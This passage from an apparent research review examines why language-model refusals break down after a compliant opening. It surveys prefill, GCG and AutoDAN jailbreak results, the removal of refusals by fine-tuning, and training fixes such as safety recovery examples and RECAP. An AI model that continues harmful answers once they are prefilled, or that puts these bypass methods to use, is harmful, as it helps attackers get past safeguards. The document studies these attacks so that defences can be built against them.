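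To find out why, Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct translation and to a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model clearly preferred the correct translation only during the first few tokens. After that it gave both sentences similar probabilities, so a translation that started wrongly was penalized almost no further. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap between the two sentences' probabilities at the later tokens. On medical text, the early preference was much stronger, and the model seldom chose a wrong start.

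This is the closest of the older results to the problem of refusal, but it supports only a partial role for exposure bias. About four-fifths of the hallucinations remained after the extra training. Minimum Risk Training changes both the loss and the source of the prefixes, so the improvement might not come entirely from training on the model's own samples.

### Fluent text and the right goal

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of recovery. He and colleagues used quality scores that are higher for text resembling Wikipedia, so a model that returns to well-formed sentences scores well even if it has dropped the subject of the prompt. The sentence about driving and machines is acceptable by that standard, even though it is useless as a translation.

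The difference is even greater for refusal. After "Sure, here is", a harmful answer can be fluent, on topic and consistent with the text so far. Pretraining favours this continuation over a refusal, because documents that begin to give instructions usually go on to give them. The same tendency towards coherent writing that helps a model recover from a garbled prefix could therefore lead it to complete a compliant one. A model might show strong self-recovery in the sense of He and colleagues while its recovery probability was close to zero.

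If a model's ordinary deviations do as little damage as their result suggests, they should seldom cause trouble on plain requests, and training on the model's own answers to those requests should add little. The findings of Arora and colleagues suggest that a model should be less likely to recover as its compliant opening gets longer, and that recovery should depend on how tokens are sampled. Wang and Sennrich's results imply that two models that behave similarly on familiar requests could differ on disguised ones, and that training on a model's own samples would close part of the gap. This third prediction is the closest to the robustness gaps seen in refusal, but all three are based on results from small models that had not been trained to refuse.

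### Evidence from current models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show larger effects than He and colleagues found, mainly because the newer experiments measure whether a task was done correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words with integer values and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. For histories of the same length, the more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

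Larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is next-token training itself, since a history full of errors makes another error the likely continuation. Models that reason at length before answering were largely immune, but this may not hold beyond simple sums. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on 8 reasoning tasks, and performance fell by 10% to 20%. The new answers tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and external feedback did not fully remove the effect.

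Both experiments mostly concern earlier turns or attempts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) comes closer to the prefix problem by editing a model's partly written answer. Adding errors to the prefix lowered later accuracy by more than correcting errors raised it.

Current models can often correct their own errors but fail to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error supplied by someone else with how often it corrects the same error in its own output. The shortfall, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5%. Adding a contrast word such as "But" or "However" led models to correct themselves more often. The paper links the blind spot to training data with few examples of self-correction. If the same holds for refusal, a model might recognise a harmful text from a user and still continue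 one that it had started itself. That would fit the exposure-bias hypothesis well, since the model would lack practice at recovering from its own errors.

It is less clear what kind of practice works. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Kumar and colleagues that models fine-tuned on examples of correction learned to fix the base model's errors but not their own. Safety recovery examples could have the same weakness because they use stored openings. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) also cites work by Ma and colleagues in which RL produced usable self-correction and SFT did not.

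Research on distillation now largely takes the mismatch for granted. In their survey, Song and Zheng treat it as the reason for training on the student's own prefixes, but give more attention to whether the teacher's guidance is still reliable after the student has made a mistake. Direct measurements are less common. *DistillLens* (2026) uses Arora and colleagues' measure and reports much lower exposure bias than standard distillation, even though its method still trains on fixed teacher-written answers. Sampling from the student is therefore not the only way to reduce the measured bias. The measure can even be negative. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) discusses such values, which arise when a student matches its teacher better on its own text than on the teacher's.

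Training on a model's own samples can also fail when the model lacks the underlying skill. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* describes an experiment in which researchers applied GRPO to models that reasoned poorly in Korean. The training did little to improve the models' reasoning in Korean, and it did not teach them to correct themselves in Korean when they were later shown their own incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

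## Llama-2: refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tested whether models still refuse once an answer has started badly. They mainly studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023, and compared it with its base model, Llama-2-7B. They repeated some of the measurements on Google's Gemma-7B. They concluded that both chat models have *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training had changed their behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of an answer.

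### A base model with a refusal opening

The chat models almost always begin their refusals with the same few words. On the 330 harmful requests of the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To test how much refusal depends on these words, the researchers set the opening words of each answer in the base models, which have had no refusal training.

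With no required opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. This fell to 14.4% when its answers had to begin with "I apologize", to 8.1% with "I am unable", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, requiring "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%.

The likely reason is that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to give instructions, so a base model has learned from ordinary text how to finish a refusal. Safety training could do well on plain requests by making a few opening words more likely, without changing what follows a compliant opening. Qi and colleagues suspect that RL from human feedback, like SFT on stored refusals, seldom trains the model on those later tokens.

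### Where safety training changed the model

The forced openings show that this shortcut exists. To see whether real safety training had taken it, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers to run the models on, and obtained one for each HEx-PHI request from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. At every position $k$ in these answers they measured

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big)$$

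where $h$ is the harmful answer and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model. A value near zero means that the chat model would continue the harmful answer just as its base model would. In both model families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

This decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the difference between chat models and their base models also fades along answers unrelated to safety, as Lin and colleagues found in earlier work cited by Qi and colleagues. Some of the fading probably comes from the text itself, since any two competent models will agree on most of the words once a sentence is under way. The KL curve shows where training changed the model, but the prefill test is needed to show how that change affects safety.

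Prefill attacks using openings from the same harmful answers had an ASR of 42.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, compared with almost zero on plain requests. The first five tokens accounted for most of the increase. The GPT-4 judge scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success, so these figures exclude partly harmful answers. The model's average recovery probability after 40 tokens was therefore at most about 43%.

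In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues tested the importance of the first tokens by protecting them during fine-tuning. Without protection, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its next-token distributions changed most at the early positions. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to these distributions, strong for the first five tokens and weak for the rest. The final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A weak penalty at every position hardly helped (86.2%). A strong penalty at every position kept the model safe but prevented it from learning useful tasks, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was 2.1%. Much of this model's safety on plain requests does seem to depend on the first few tokens of its response.

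### Safety recovery examples

If the model never learned what to do after a compliant prefix, the obvious remedy is to train it on responses that begin with one and then refuse. Qi and colleagues did this, calling such responses safety recovery examples.

They started with 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing collection and none of them in the test sets. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a refusal $r$ to each request. A copy of the same model, which fine-tuning had stripped of its refusals, wrote a harmful answer $h$. Each time a triplet of request, harmful answer and refusal came up in training, the researchers drew a number $k$ and placed the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. The full loss was

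$$L = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

with $\alpha = 0.2$. The first term raises only the probability of the refusal. The harmful tokens are part of the condition, so the model does not learn to write them. The second term uses harmless instructions $x'$ from the Alpaca dataset, with answers $y'$ by the original model, to hold its ordinary behaviour in place.

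Each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and training ran through the triplets ten times. Over 160 updates, the model was trained about 1,280 times on a refusal that followed a harmful opening. The examples read oddly because they break off in the middle of an instruction and switch to a refusal, and Qi and colleagues think sampling from a model would be unlikely to produce them.

The training raised the KL divergence from the base model at the later positions of harmful answers, and ASR fell on every attack they tried:

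| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

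GCG is an adaptive attack that searches for a string to add to the request. The last two rows come from an attack that samples answers to the same question under many settings and keeps the worst one. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other sets of harmful requests. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, a small loss of general usefulness, though AlpacaEval does not measure over-refusal.

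### Coverage without on-policy sampling

These results support the first half of the exposure-bias hypothesis. As the coverage argument predicts, a model trained on data containing compliant prefixes could recover from them. However, the main comparison is with the original model, so some of the gain may have come from more safety training alone. Comparing it with a copy trained on the same extra refusals, but without the harmful openings, would have shown how much.

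These results give no support to the second half of the hypothesis, that the prefixes should come from the model's own samples. Qi and colleagues used plain SFT with stored openings written by a fine-tuned copy of the model. Recovery also carried over to the openings in the prefill test, which came from a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The proof by Akhondzadeh and colleagues that stored answers can leave recovery undetermined still holds, but in this case shared parameters seem to have made up for much of what the data left out.

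They did not fill in everything, as the GCG results show. Suppose that GCG only made compliant openings more likely and that the repaired model still recovered from them as often as it did in the prefill test. The attack could then succeed on no more than about 3% to 5% of HEx-PHI requests, even if it produced a compliant opening every time. The measured rate was 18.4%. That figure averages the three most successful of ten runs, but the limit should hold for any run, so the selection cannot explain the difference. The GCG test also used the official system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each request that stresses safety, while the prefill test used no system prompt. This should have made GCG's task harder.

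So the added string must either have directly lowered the chance of recovery or led to openings unlike those in the prefill test. Both are plausible. A prefix includes the prompt, and every safety recovery example began with a plain request, so the model had never been trained to recover when the prompt contained an attack string. On this reading, the remaining failures still come from gaps in training coverage, of prompts as well as openings.

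### How far the repair reaches

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B that had received this kind of recovery training. It used much longer prefills, up to thousands of tokens, and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase. After a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, the Gemma model with recovery training refused 47.0% to 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the model without it.

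Recovery training of this kind places the refusal within the first hundred tokens, yet the model still switched to refusing about half the time at five times that depth. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure because an attacker can always supply a longer opening than the training covered, but it is also a sign of considerable generalisation.

Recovery training helped less against attacks on the prompt. AutoDAN, an attack that produces readable prompts, succeeded on 94% of requests to the repaired Gemma model and 92% of requests to the original, so the training did not help there. The repair did make Llama-2 more robust to prompt attacks, but Zhang and colleagues report that it also increased over-refusal. Over-refusal did not increase for Gemma on XSTest, where the repaired model refused 12.8% of the safe questions and the original refused 14.0%.

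The learned recovery was also fragile. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 updates of fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data cut the repaired Gemma model's refusals from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens were prefilled. Qi and colleagues had reported that their repaired model held up better than the original under harmless fine-tuning. After training on a summarisation dataset, for example, it gave harmful answers to 2.1% of requests, against 23.4% for the original. The two findings are compatible because Qi and colleagues tested plain requests, without prefilling. A model can keep refusing plain requests after further training even if it no longer recovers from a bad opening. That would be a problem for developers who add recovery training before other training stages.

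### Newer models

Llama-2 is an old model by now, but the pattern has held up in its successors. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, repeated the KL measurement on Llama-3.1-8B and found a decline from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. A prefill of only four tokens had an ASR of 47.5% on the chat model, close to the 42.1% for Llama-2 with five. (They attribute the decline to weaker gradients at later positions, which is a rival to the explanation from coverage.)

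Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, give some of the most recent figures. They tested each model with no prefill, with a short fixed opening and with the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged only the text that the model itself had added:

| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
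| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9–10.1% | 54.1–65.2% | 88.0–90.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 0–5.0% | 80.5–89.0% | 90.6–94.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0–1.3% | 64.2–79.0% | 83.0–91.7% |

The two 2026 models refuse plain requests more reliably than Llama-3.1 but do worse after a short prefill. A test limited to plain requests would have wrongly ranked them as more robust than Llama-3.1. All three models are small. Yang and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so the table does not cover models that reason before they answer.

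The rise from the short prefill to the long one is consistent with Arora and colleagues' findings on accumulating errors. *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2025 paper on repairing refusal, also reports a clear rise with length on 100 AdvBench requests. However, a long prefill also gives the model more harmful material to continue, which may make compliance easier for reasons unrelated to exposure bias.

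Larger models are affected too. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, which they consider one of the more deeply aligned models, refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. The broadest survey, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), tested 50 open-weight models from six providers and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models in a family were generally no safer than smaller ones, though some reasoning models partly resisted the attacks. The survey's attack success rates often exceed 95%, but they cannot be compared directly with the single-attempt figures above because the attacker gets many attempts at each request.

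### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model might continue a harmful answer because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. To distinguish these cases, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the model's hidden states pointed towards words such as "harmful" and, separately, towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Both signals weakened as a prefill went on. The refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal stayed above that level and was still detectable when the model began generating its own text.

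They then pushed the refusal signal back up while the model read the prefill and wrote its answer, without retraining the model. ASR with a short prefill fell to 3.8% or less on all three models. As a control, they applied the same kind of push in random directions. This left ASR between 34.5% and 49.5% on Llama-3.1, Qwen3.5 and the older Qwen3-8B, but lowered it to 0.3% on Gemma-4. For Gemma-4, at least, the method's success is therefore weak evidence about the refusal signal in particular.

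Zhang and colleagues restored refusals in a simpler way. In every chat model's input, a marker opens the assistant's turn, and refusal training teaches the model to refuse right after that marker. Inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, even after 500 tokens, restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%.

The models in these experiments were already able to refuse, but they tended not to once they were halfway through an answer. This resembles the blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* and fits the idea that refusal training covers too few prefixes, although differences in where training signals are strongest could explain it about as well.

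### Later forms of recovery training

Several groups have since tried to improve on the 2024 recipe. Bach and colleagues also train on stored harmful answers, but they use a target distribution at each position instead of a single refusal. The targets come from a teacher that exaggerates the effect of the original safety training by taking 1.2 times the chat model's raw token scores and subtracting 0.2 times the base model's. A further penalty makes tokens less likely if the base model prefers them more than the chat model does. They report that ASR fell by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models. Like training on the safety recovery examples, this is off-policy.

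*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) first searches for the altered partial answer from which the current model most strongly favours a harmful continuation, then trains the model to refuse from there. This brings training somewhat closer to the model's own behaviour, because the model's current weaknesses determine which partial answers it trains on, although it does not write them itself. *Self-ReSET* (2026) applies the idea of recovery to reasoning models, where the unsafe prefix may be in the reasoning before the answer.

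Models may not always need to practise on compliant prefixes to resist them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence aimed mainly at attacks on the prompt, and separately tests it against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. The defence reduced the average ASR for prefills across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, ASR never exceeded 5.5%, so the other two models must have averaged at least 46%. The paper acknowledges that some models may need training on prefilled answers. This is mixed evidence for the exposure-bias hypothesis, since three models apparently learned to resist compliant prefixes without practising on them, while the other two seem to have learned little resistance.

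The model family also mattered in *ShallowDefend* (2026), which tested prefills on models that had first committed to refusing. Before the paper's training, a handful of harmful tokens removed most of the protection this commitment gave. After training, the Llama model stayed well protected against short prefills, and its protection weakened gradually as the prefills grew longer. Qwen3 improved only slightly, and its trained and untrained versions became indistinguishable with longer prefills.

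## Whether reinforcement learning reaches the harmful states

Safety recovery examples train a model to return to refusing after a compliant prefix, but someone has to supply the prefixes. RL seems to make this unnecessary, because the model writes its own prefixes and the reward covers them. Qi and colleagues doubt that this works for refusal. They argue that once RL has taught a model to open with a refusal, its samples almost never start with a compliant prefix, so it is rarely penalized for failing to turn back. How strong this objection is depends on how rare compliant prefixes are during training.

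### How often training meets a compliant opening

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 prompts in one training run. Of those prompts, 1,000 were harmful requests, which received 16,000 answers in total. If 1% of answers to harmful requests had a compliant opening, a run of that size would include about 160 such openings. At a rate of 0.001%, the expected number would be 0.16.

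After reaching a compliant prefix, the model must also sometimes recover from it before the reward can reinforce recovery. With a recovery probability of 0.05, 800 visits contain about 40 recoveries, and 160 visits contain eight. Qi and colleagues' stored examples gave Llama-2 about 1,280 recoveries to copy. Penalising the failed samples also helps, but it does not show the model a refusal.

GRPO loses more of the signal because a group of answers provides none when they all earn the same reward. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is harmful, a 1% chance of a compliant opening and a 5% chance of recovering from it would leave about 86% of groups of 16 with no signal.

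RL also tends to fix the opening before it improves recovery. Let $c$ again be the chance of a compliant opening and $r$ the recovery probability. If a refusal earns 1 and a harmful answer earns 0, the expected reward is

$$J = 1 - c\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose that the opening and the recovery are two decisions, each with its own adjustable parameter, the log-odds of making the safe choice. The slope of $J$ is then $c(1-c)(1-r)$ for the opening and $c\,r(1-r)$ for recovery, and the ratio between them is

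$$\frac{\text{slope for the opening}}{\text{slope for recovery}} = \frac{1 - c}{r}$$

For a model that starts with $c = 0.5$ and $r = 0.05$, the pressure to fix the opening is ten times as strong as the pressure to improve recovery. Both slopes contain the factor $c$, so both kinds of learning slow down as compliant openings become rare. If training follows these slopes exactly, recovery rises from 5% to only about 7% by the time compliant openings have fallen to 1%, and to only about 12% by the time they have fallen to 0.001%. In a real network the two decisions share parameters, so learning to refuse at the opening could also improve recovery. The calculation therefore gives the direction of the pressure but does not predict actual recovery rates.

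Llama-2-7B-Chat fits the objection, since it was trained with RL from human feedback and still failed the prefill test about half the time. Without results for the model from just before the RL stage, it is unclear how much recovery RL added.

The same rarity can also keep a model from learning harmful behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes GRPO training in an environment where models could learn harmful exploitation. The base models Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B learned it readily, while some chat models of the same size learned little or none. The paper attributes this to safety training having made harmful samples unlikely, since RL can reinforce only what a model already produces. By the same reasoning, a safety-trained model would get little practice during RL at recovering from harmful states.

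### Ways to reach these states more often

Developers can add attacked prompts to the RL set. If an attack raises the chance of a compliant opening to 60%, 9,600 of 16,000 answers to harmful requests will have one, instead of 160. That number falls again as the model learns to refuse those attacks at the opening, so the benefit lasts only while the attacks keep changing or keep working.

Another option is to sample at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds between two openings, so a 1% chance of compliance becomes 9%, and a 0.001% chance becomes 0.3%, or about 250 compliant openings in 80,000 answers instead of one. The attack that varied Llama-2's sampling settings showed that sampling can find such openings. But a higher temperature affects every later token too, so both the harmful text and any recovery from it may be less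 coherent than what the model writes in normal use. The samples are also no longer strictly on-policy for a model that normally runs at a lower temperature.

Reasoning models may need neither of these measures. They write out their thinking before they answer, and they can spend hundreds of words on a harmful plan before they decide what to do. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that learned to reason from the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They scored the safety of its final answers alone, and then of the answers and reasoning together. The full outputs were markedly less safe, which suggests that the model sometimes wrote harmful content in its reasoning and still ended with an acceptable answer. RL should therefore reach harmful states more often in a model like this than in Llama-2, which usually commits to refusing or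 complying in its first few words.

Longer reasoning can also reduce safety. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a thinking stage, and on questions about deception it scored 0.71 for safety with thinking and 0.90 without it.

### RL and SFT on the same safety prompts

Jia and colleagues then compared RL with SFT as safety training for reasoning models. Their main SFT dataset was STAR-1, about 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about a request before answering safely. For RL, they drew prompts from the same distribution but let the model write its own answers. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored those answers. The REINFORCE++ algorithm then used the scores to update the model that wrote them.

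They measured safety on two benchmarks, AttaQ and AIR-Bench. AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, and another reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk drawn from regulations and company policies, and GPT-4o judges how often a model refuses. They tested reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on three sets of mathematics problems.

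| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2% | 92.0% | 46.3% | 30.5% |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 91.8% | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 92.3% | 49.5% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5% | 96.4% | 74.2% | 40.6% |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 95.5% | 74.7% | 42.6% |
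| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 96.4% | 75.2% | 44.1% |

RL gave the safest version of both models, but SFT on STAR-1 had already produced most of the gain. On AttaQ, SFT raised the DeepSeek model's score by 0.39 and RL by 0.41. RL's advantage was larger on AIR-Bench, at 0.07 for both models. RL also preserved reasoning slightly better on most tests, although Qwen3-8B did worse on GPQA-Diamond after RL than after SFT.

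The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL. Training on another safety dataset, SafeChain, did not make the DeepSeek model safer on AttaQ and lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.73 to 0.49. Contrastive pivot optimization, a preference method trained on a third dataset, almost matched RL on Qwen3-8B (0.79 and 0.55) but fell well short on the DeepSeek model (0.59 and 0.41).

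SFT and RL differed in more than the source of the prefixes. SFT made five passes over stored answers, while RL kept generating new ones. DeepSeek-R1's outputs determined what the model learned to refuse in SFT, and the reward model's scores determined it in RL. The RL algorithm also penalised drift from the starting model, which could explain why reasoning suffered less. Any of these differences could have produced an advantage of 0.02 or 0.07.

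SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suspect the gain was small because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers. They found that the DeepSeek-derived model predicted that text better than Granite did. This fits the idea that off-policy data works less well the further it is from what the model would write. However, Granite started out safer, which left it less room to improve, and the comparison involves only two models.

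Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain each version of the model was about the next token partway through unsafe reasoning. They used passages in which the original DeepSeek model reconsidered its course, at words such as "wait" and "but". On harmful questions, the average entropy (a measure of this uncertainty) was 0.24 bits for the original, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after RL. They interpret the low figure after RL as a sign that the model explores unsafe paths less, but a model that was certain to comply would also have low entropy. A more direct test of recovery would have been to let each version continue from those points and count the refusals.

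The study therefore gives little evidence about robustness gaps. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test targeted attacks, and they report no prefill results or attack success rates. Greater over-refusal could account for some of RL's advantage, because refusing raises a model's AIR-Bench score and neither safety benchmark includes harmless requests.

### RECAP: starting from another model's mistake

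Peng and colleagues ensured that training reached harmful states by starting the model in them. They first showed how strongly the opening of a reasoning model's reasoning affects the safety of its answers. When they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the first 200 words of a much less safe model's reasoning, the share of its answers judged safe fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that share rose from 57.8% to 71.2% when it continued the 32B model's reasoning.

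The RECAP training method prefills flawed reasoning for half of the safety-related prompts. For harmful requests, the first 500 words of reasoning come from a weakly aligned model that has begun to go along with the request. For harmless requests, they come from an over-cautious model that has begun to refuse. The model being trained continues from there, and its final answer determines the reward. The loss covers only the tokens that the trained model wrote, so that model doesn't learn to reproduce the flawed reasoning. Training otherwise uses standard DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

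The training set had 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. With 16 answers per prompt, about 8,000 answers to harmful requests began from flawed reasoning. If 1% of its openings were compliant, ordinary RL would reach compliant prefixes about 160 times in the same run.

The table compares RECAP with SFT and ordinary DAPO on the same dataset. Each cell gives the result for DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B, then for DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B. On harmful requests, higher scores mean safer answers. For StrongREJECT, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% minus the score.

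| Test | Original | SFT | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain harmful requests | 57.8 / 68.7 | 73.5 / 85.4 | 96.8 / 99.0 | 99.7 / 99.0 |
| StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning prefilled | 45.1 / 49.2 | 57.5 / 59.1 | 79.2 / 80.5 | 98.7 / 98.1 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 24.4 / 34.4 | 71.6 / 70.0 | 72.9 / 77.6 | 88.8 / 91.7 |
| FORTRESS, expert-written attacks | 60.8 / 57.9 | 74.3 / 74.5 | 68.9 / 67.9 | 86.8 / 80.2 |
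| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 90.4 / 96.0 | 80.0 / 90.0 | 78.0 / 96.8 | 91.9 / 96.8 |
| FORTRESS, harmless requests answered | 90.0 / 95.0 | 82.4 / 96.0 | 82.8 / 95.0 | 91.8 / 97.6 |
| MATH500 | 81.0 / 86.4 | 81.9 / 89.6 | 82.2 / 88.8 | 83.6 / 90.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 90.3 / 95.2 | 91.3 / 95.9 | 93.7 / 97.2 | 93.7 / 97.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0 / 86.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 66.7 / 86.7 | 70.0 / 86.7 |

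In the Qwen results, ordinary RL and RECAP both scored 99.0% on plain harmful requests, but when flawed reasoning was prefilled, ordinary RL scored 80.5% and RECAP scored 98.1%. Both versions answered the same share of XSTest questions, so extra caution is unlikely to explain RECAP's higher score. They were trained with the same prompts, reward and algorithm, and differed only in where some of the training answers began.

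Ordinary RL did improve recovery, though. It beat SFT by more than 21 points on the prefilled test for both models, without any prefilling in training. The models may have produced enough flawed reasoning during RL to learn from it, or their better general refusal may have carried over to the prefilled prefixes. The table doesn't show which explanation is right. On the FORTRESS attacks, SFT did better than RL by 5 to 7 points.

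Human scoring supports the main result. Three people re-scored 250 of the responses and judged 92.8% of RECAP's safe, compared with 82.0% for ordinary RL. GPT-4o's figures for the same responses were within one percentage point of these.

### Which parts of RECAP matter

Peng and colleagues varied the method on the Llama model, using only the 2,000 safety-related prompts and prefilling only the harmful requests. When they varied the share of those requests that began with flawed reasoning, recovery and resistance to disguised requests improved at different rates:

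| Share prefilled | Prefilled test | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS attacks | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RL) | 87.5% | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |

When a quarter of the harmful requests in training were prefilled with flawed reasoning, the model usually recovered from such reasoning but was no better at resisting disguised requests. Its resistance improved only with more prefilling, and fell again when every harmful request was prefilled. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model trained only from flawed starts doesn't learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. As with Llama-2's recovery training, high recovery on a prefill test did not guarantee resistance to attacks on the prompt.

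Training on longer passages of flawed reasoning helped up to a point. The model scored 93.0% on the prefilled test with 100-word passages and 98.4% with 500-word passages. At 700 words, the score fell to 97.1%, and the share of XSTest questions the model answered fell from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The most informative ablation varied the kind of reasoning used as the prefill during training. Training from unsafe reasoning gave 96.8% on the prefilled test, compared with 82.4% for ordinary RL and 57.8% for training from safe reasoning. On WildJailbreak the scores were 89.5%, 63.4% and 33.9%, in the same order. Prefilling alone therefore did not produce the gain. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn the reward by continuing it and has nothing to correct. The two ordinary-RL baselines in these ablations scored 87.5% and 82.4% on the same prefilled test, so differences of a few points between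 settings mean little, but the differences between unsafe reasoning, ordinary RL and safe reasoning are far larger.

RECAP's gains extended to attacks not used in its training. Under GCG, the Llama model answered safely 88.1% of the time after RECAP and 71.0% after ordinary RL (ASRs of about 12% and 29%). When Peng and colleagues replaced the model's entire reasoning with flawed text, so that it had to answer without any reasoning of its own, the safe-answer rates were 98.1% after RECAP and 70.3% after ordinary RL. In another test, they reinserted the flawed reasoning each time the model finished an answer. After three rounds, the rates were 97.4% with RECAP and 69.7% with ordinary RL.

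On WildJailbreak without prefilling, the model also reconsidered its course more often after RECAP (74.2% of cases) than after ordinary RL (43.9%). On the prefilled test, about 69% of the first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. This is evidence that it had learned more than just to spot where the inserted text ended.

### Why RECAP counts both for and against the hypothesis

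RECAP supports the claim that practice at harmful states makes a model more robust. It also supports Qi and colleagues' objection that ordinary RL doesn't reach those states often enough, since deliberately starting answers there would otherwise have made little difference. But the objection seems too strong for reasoning models, because ordinary RL closed more than half the gap between the original models and RECAP on the prefilled test.

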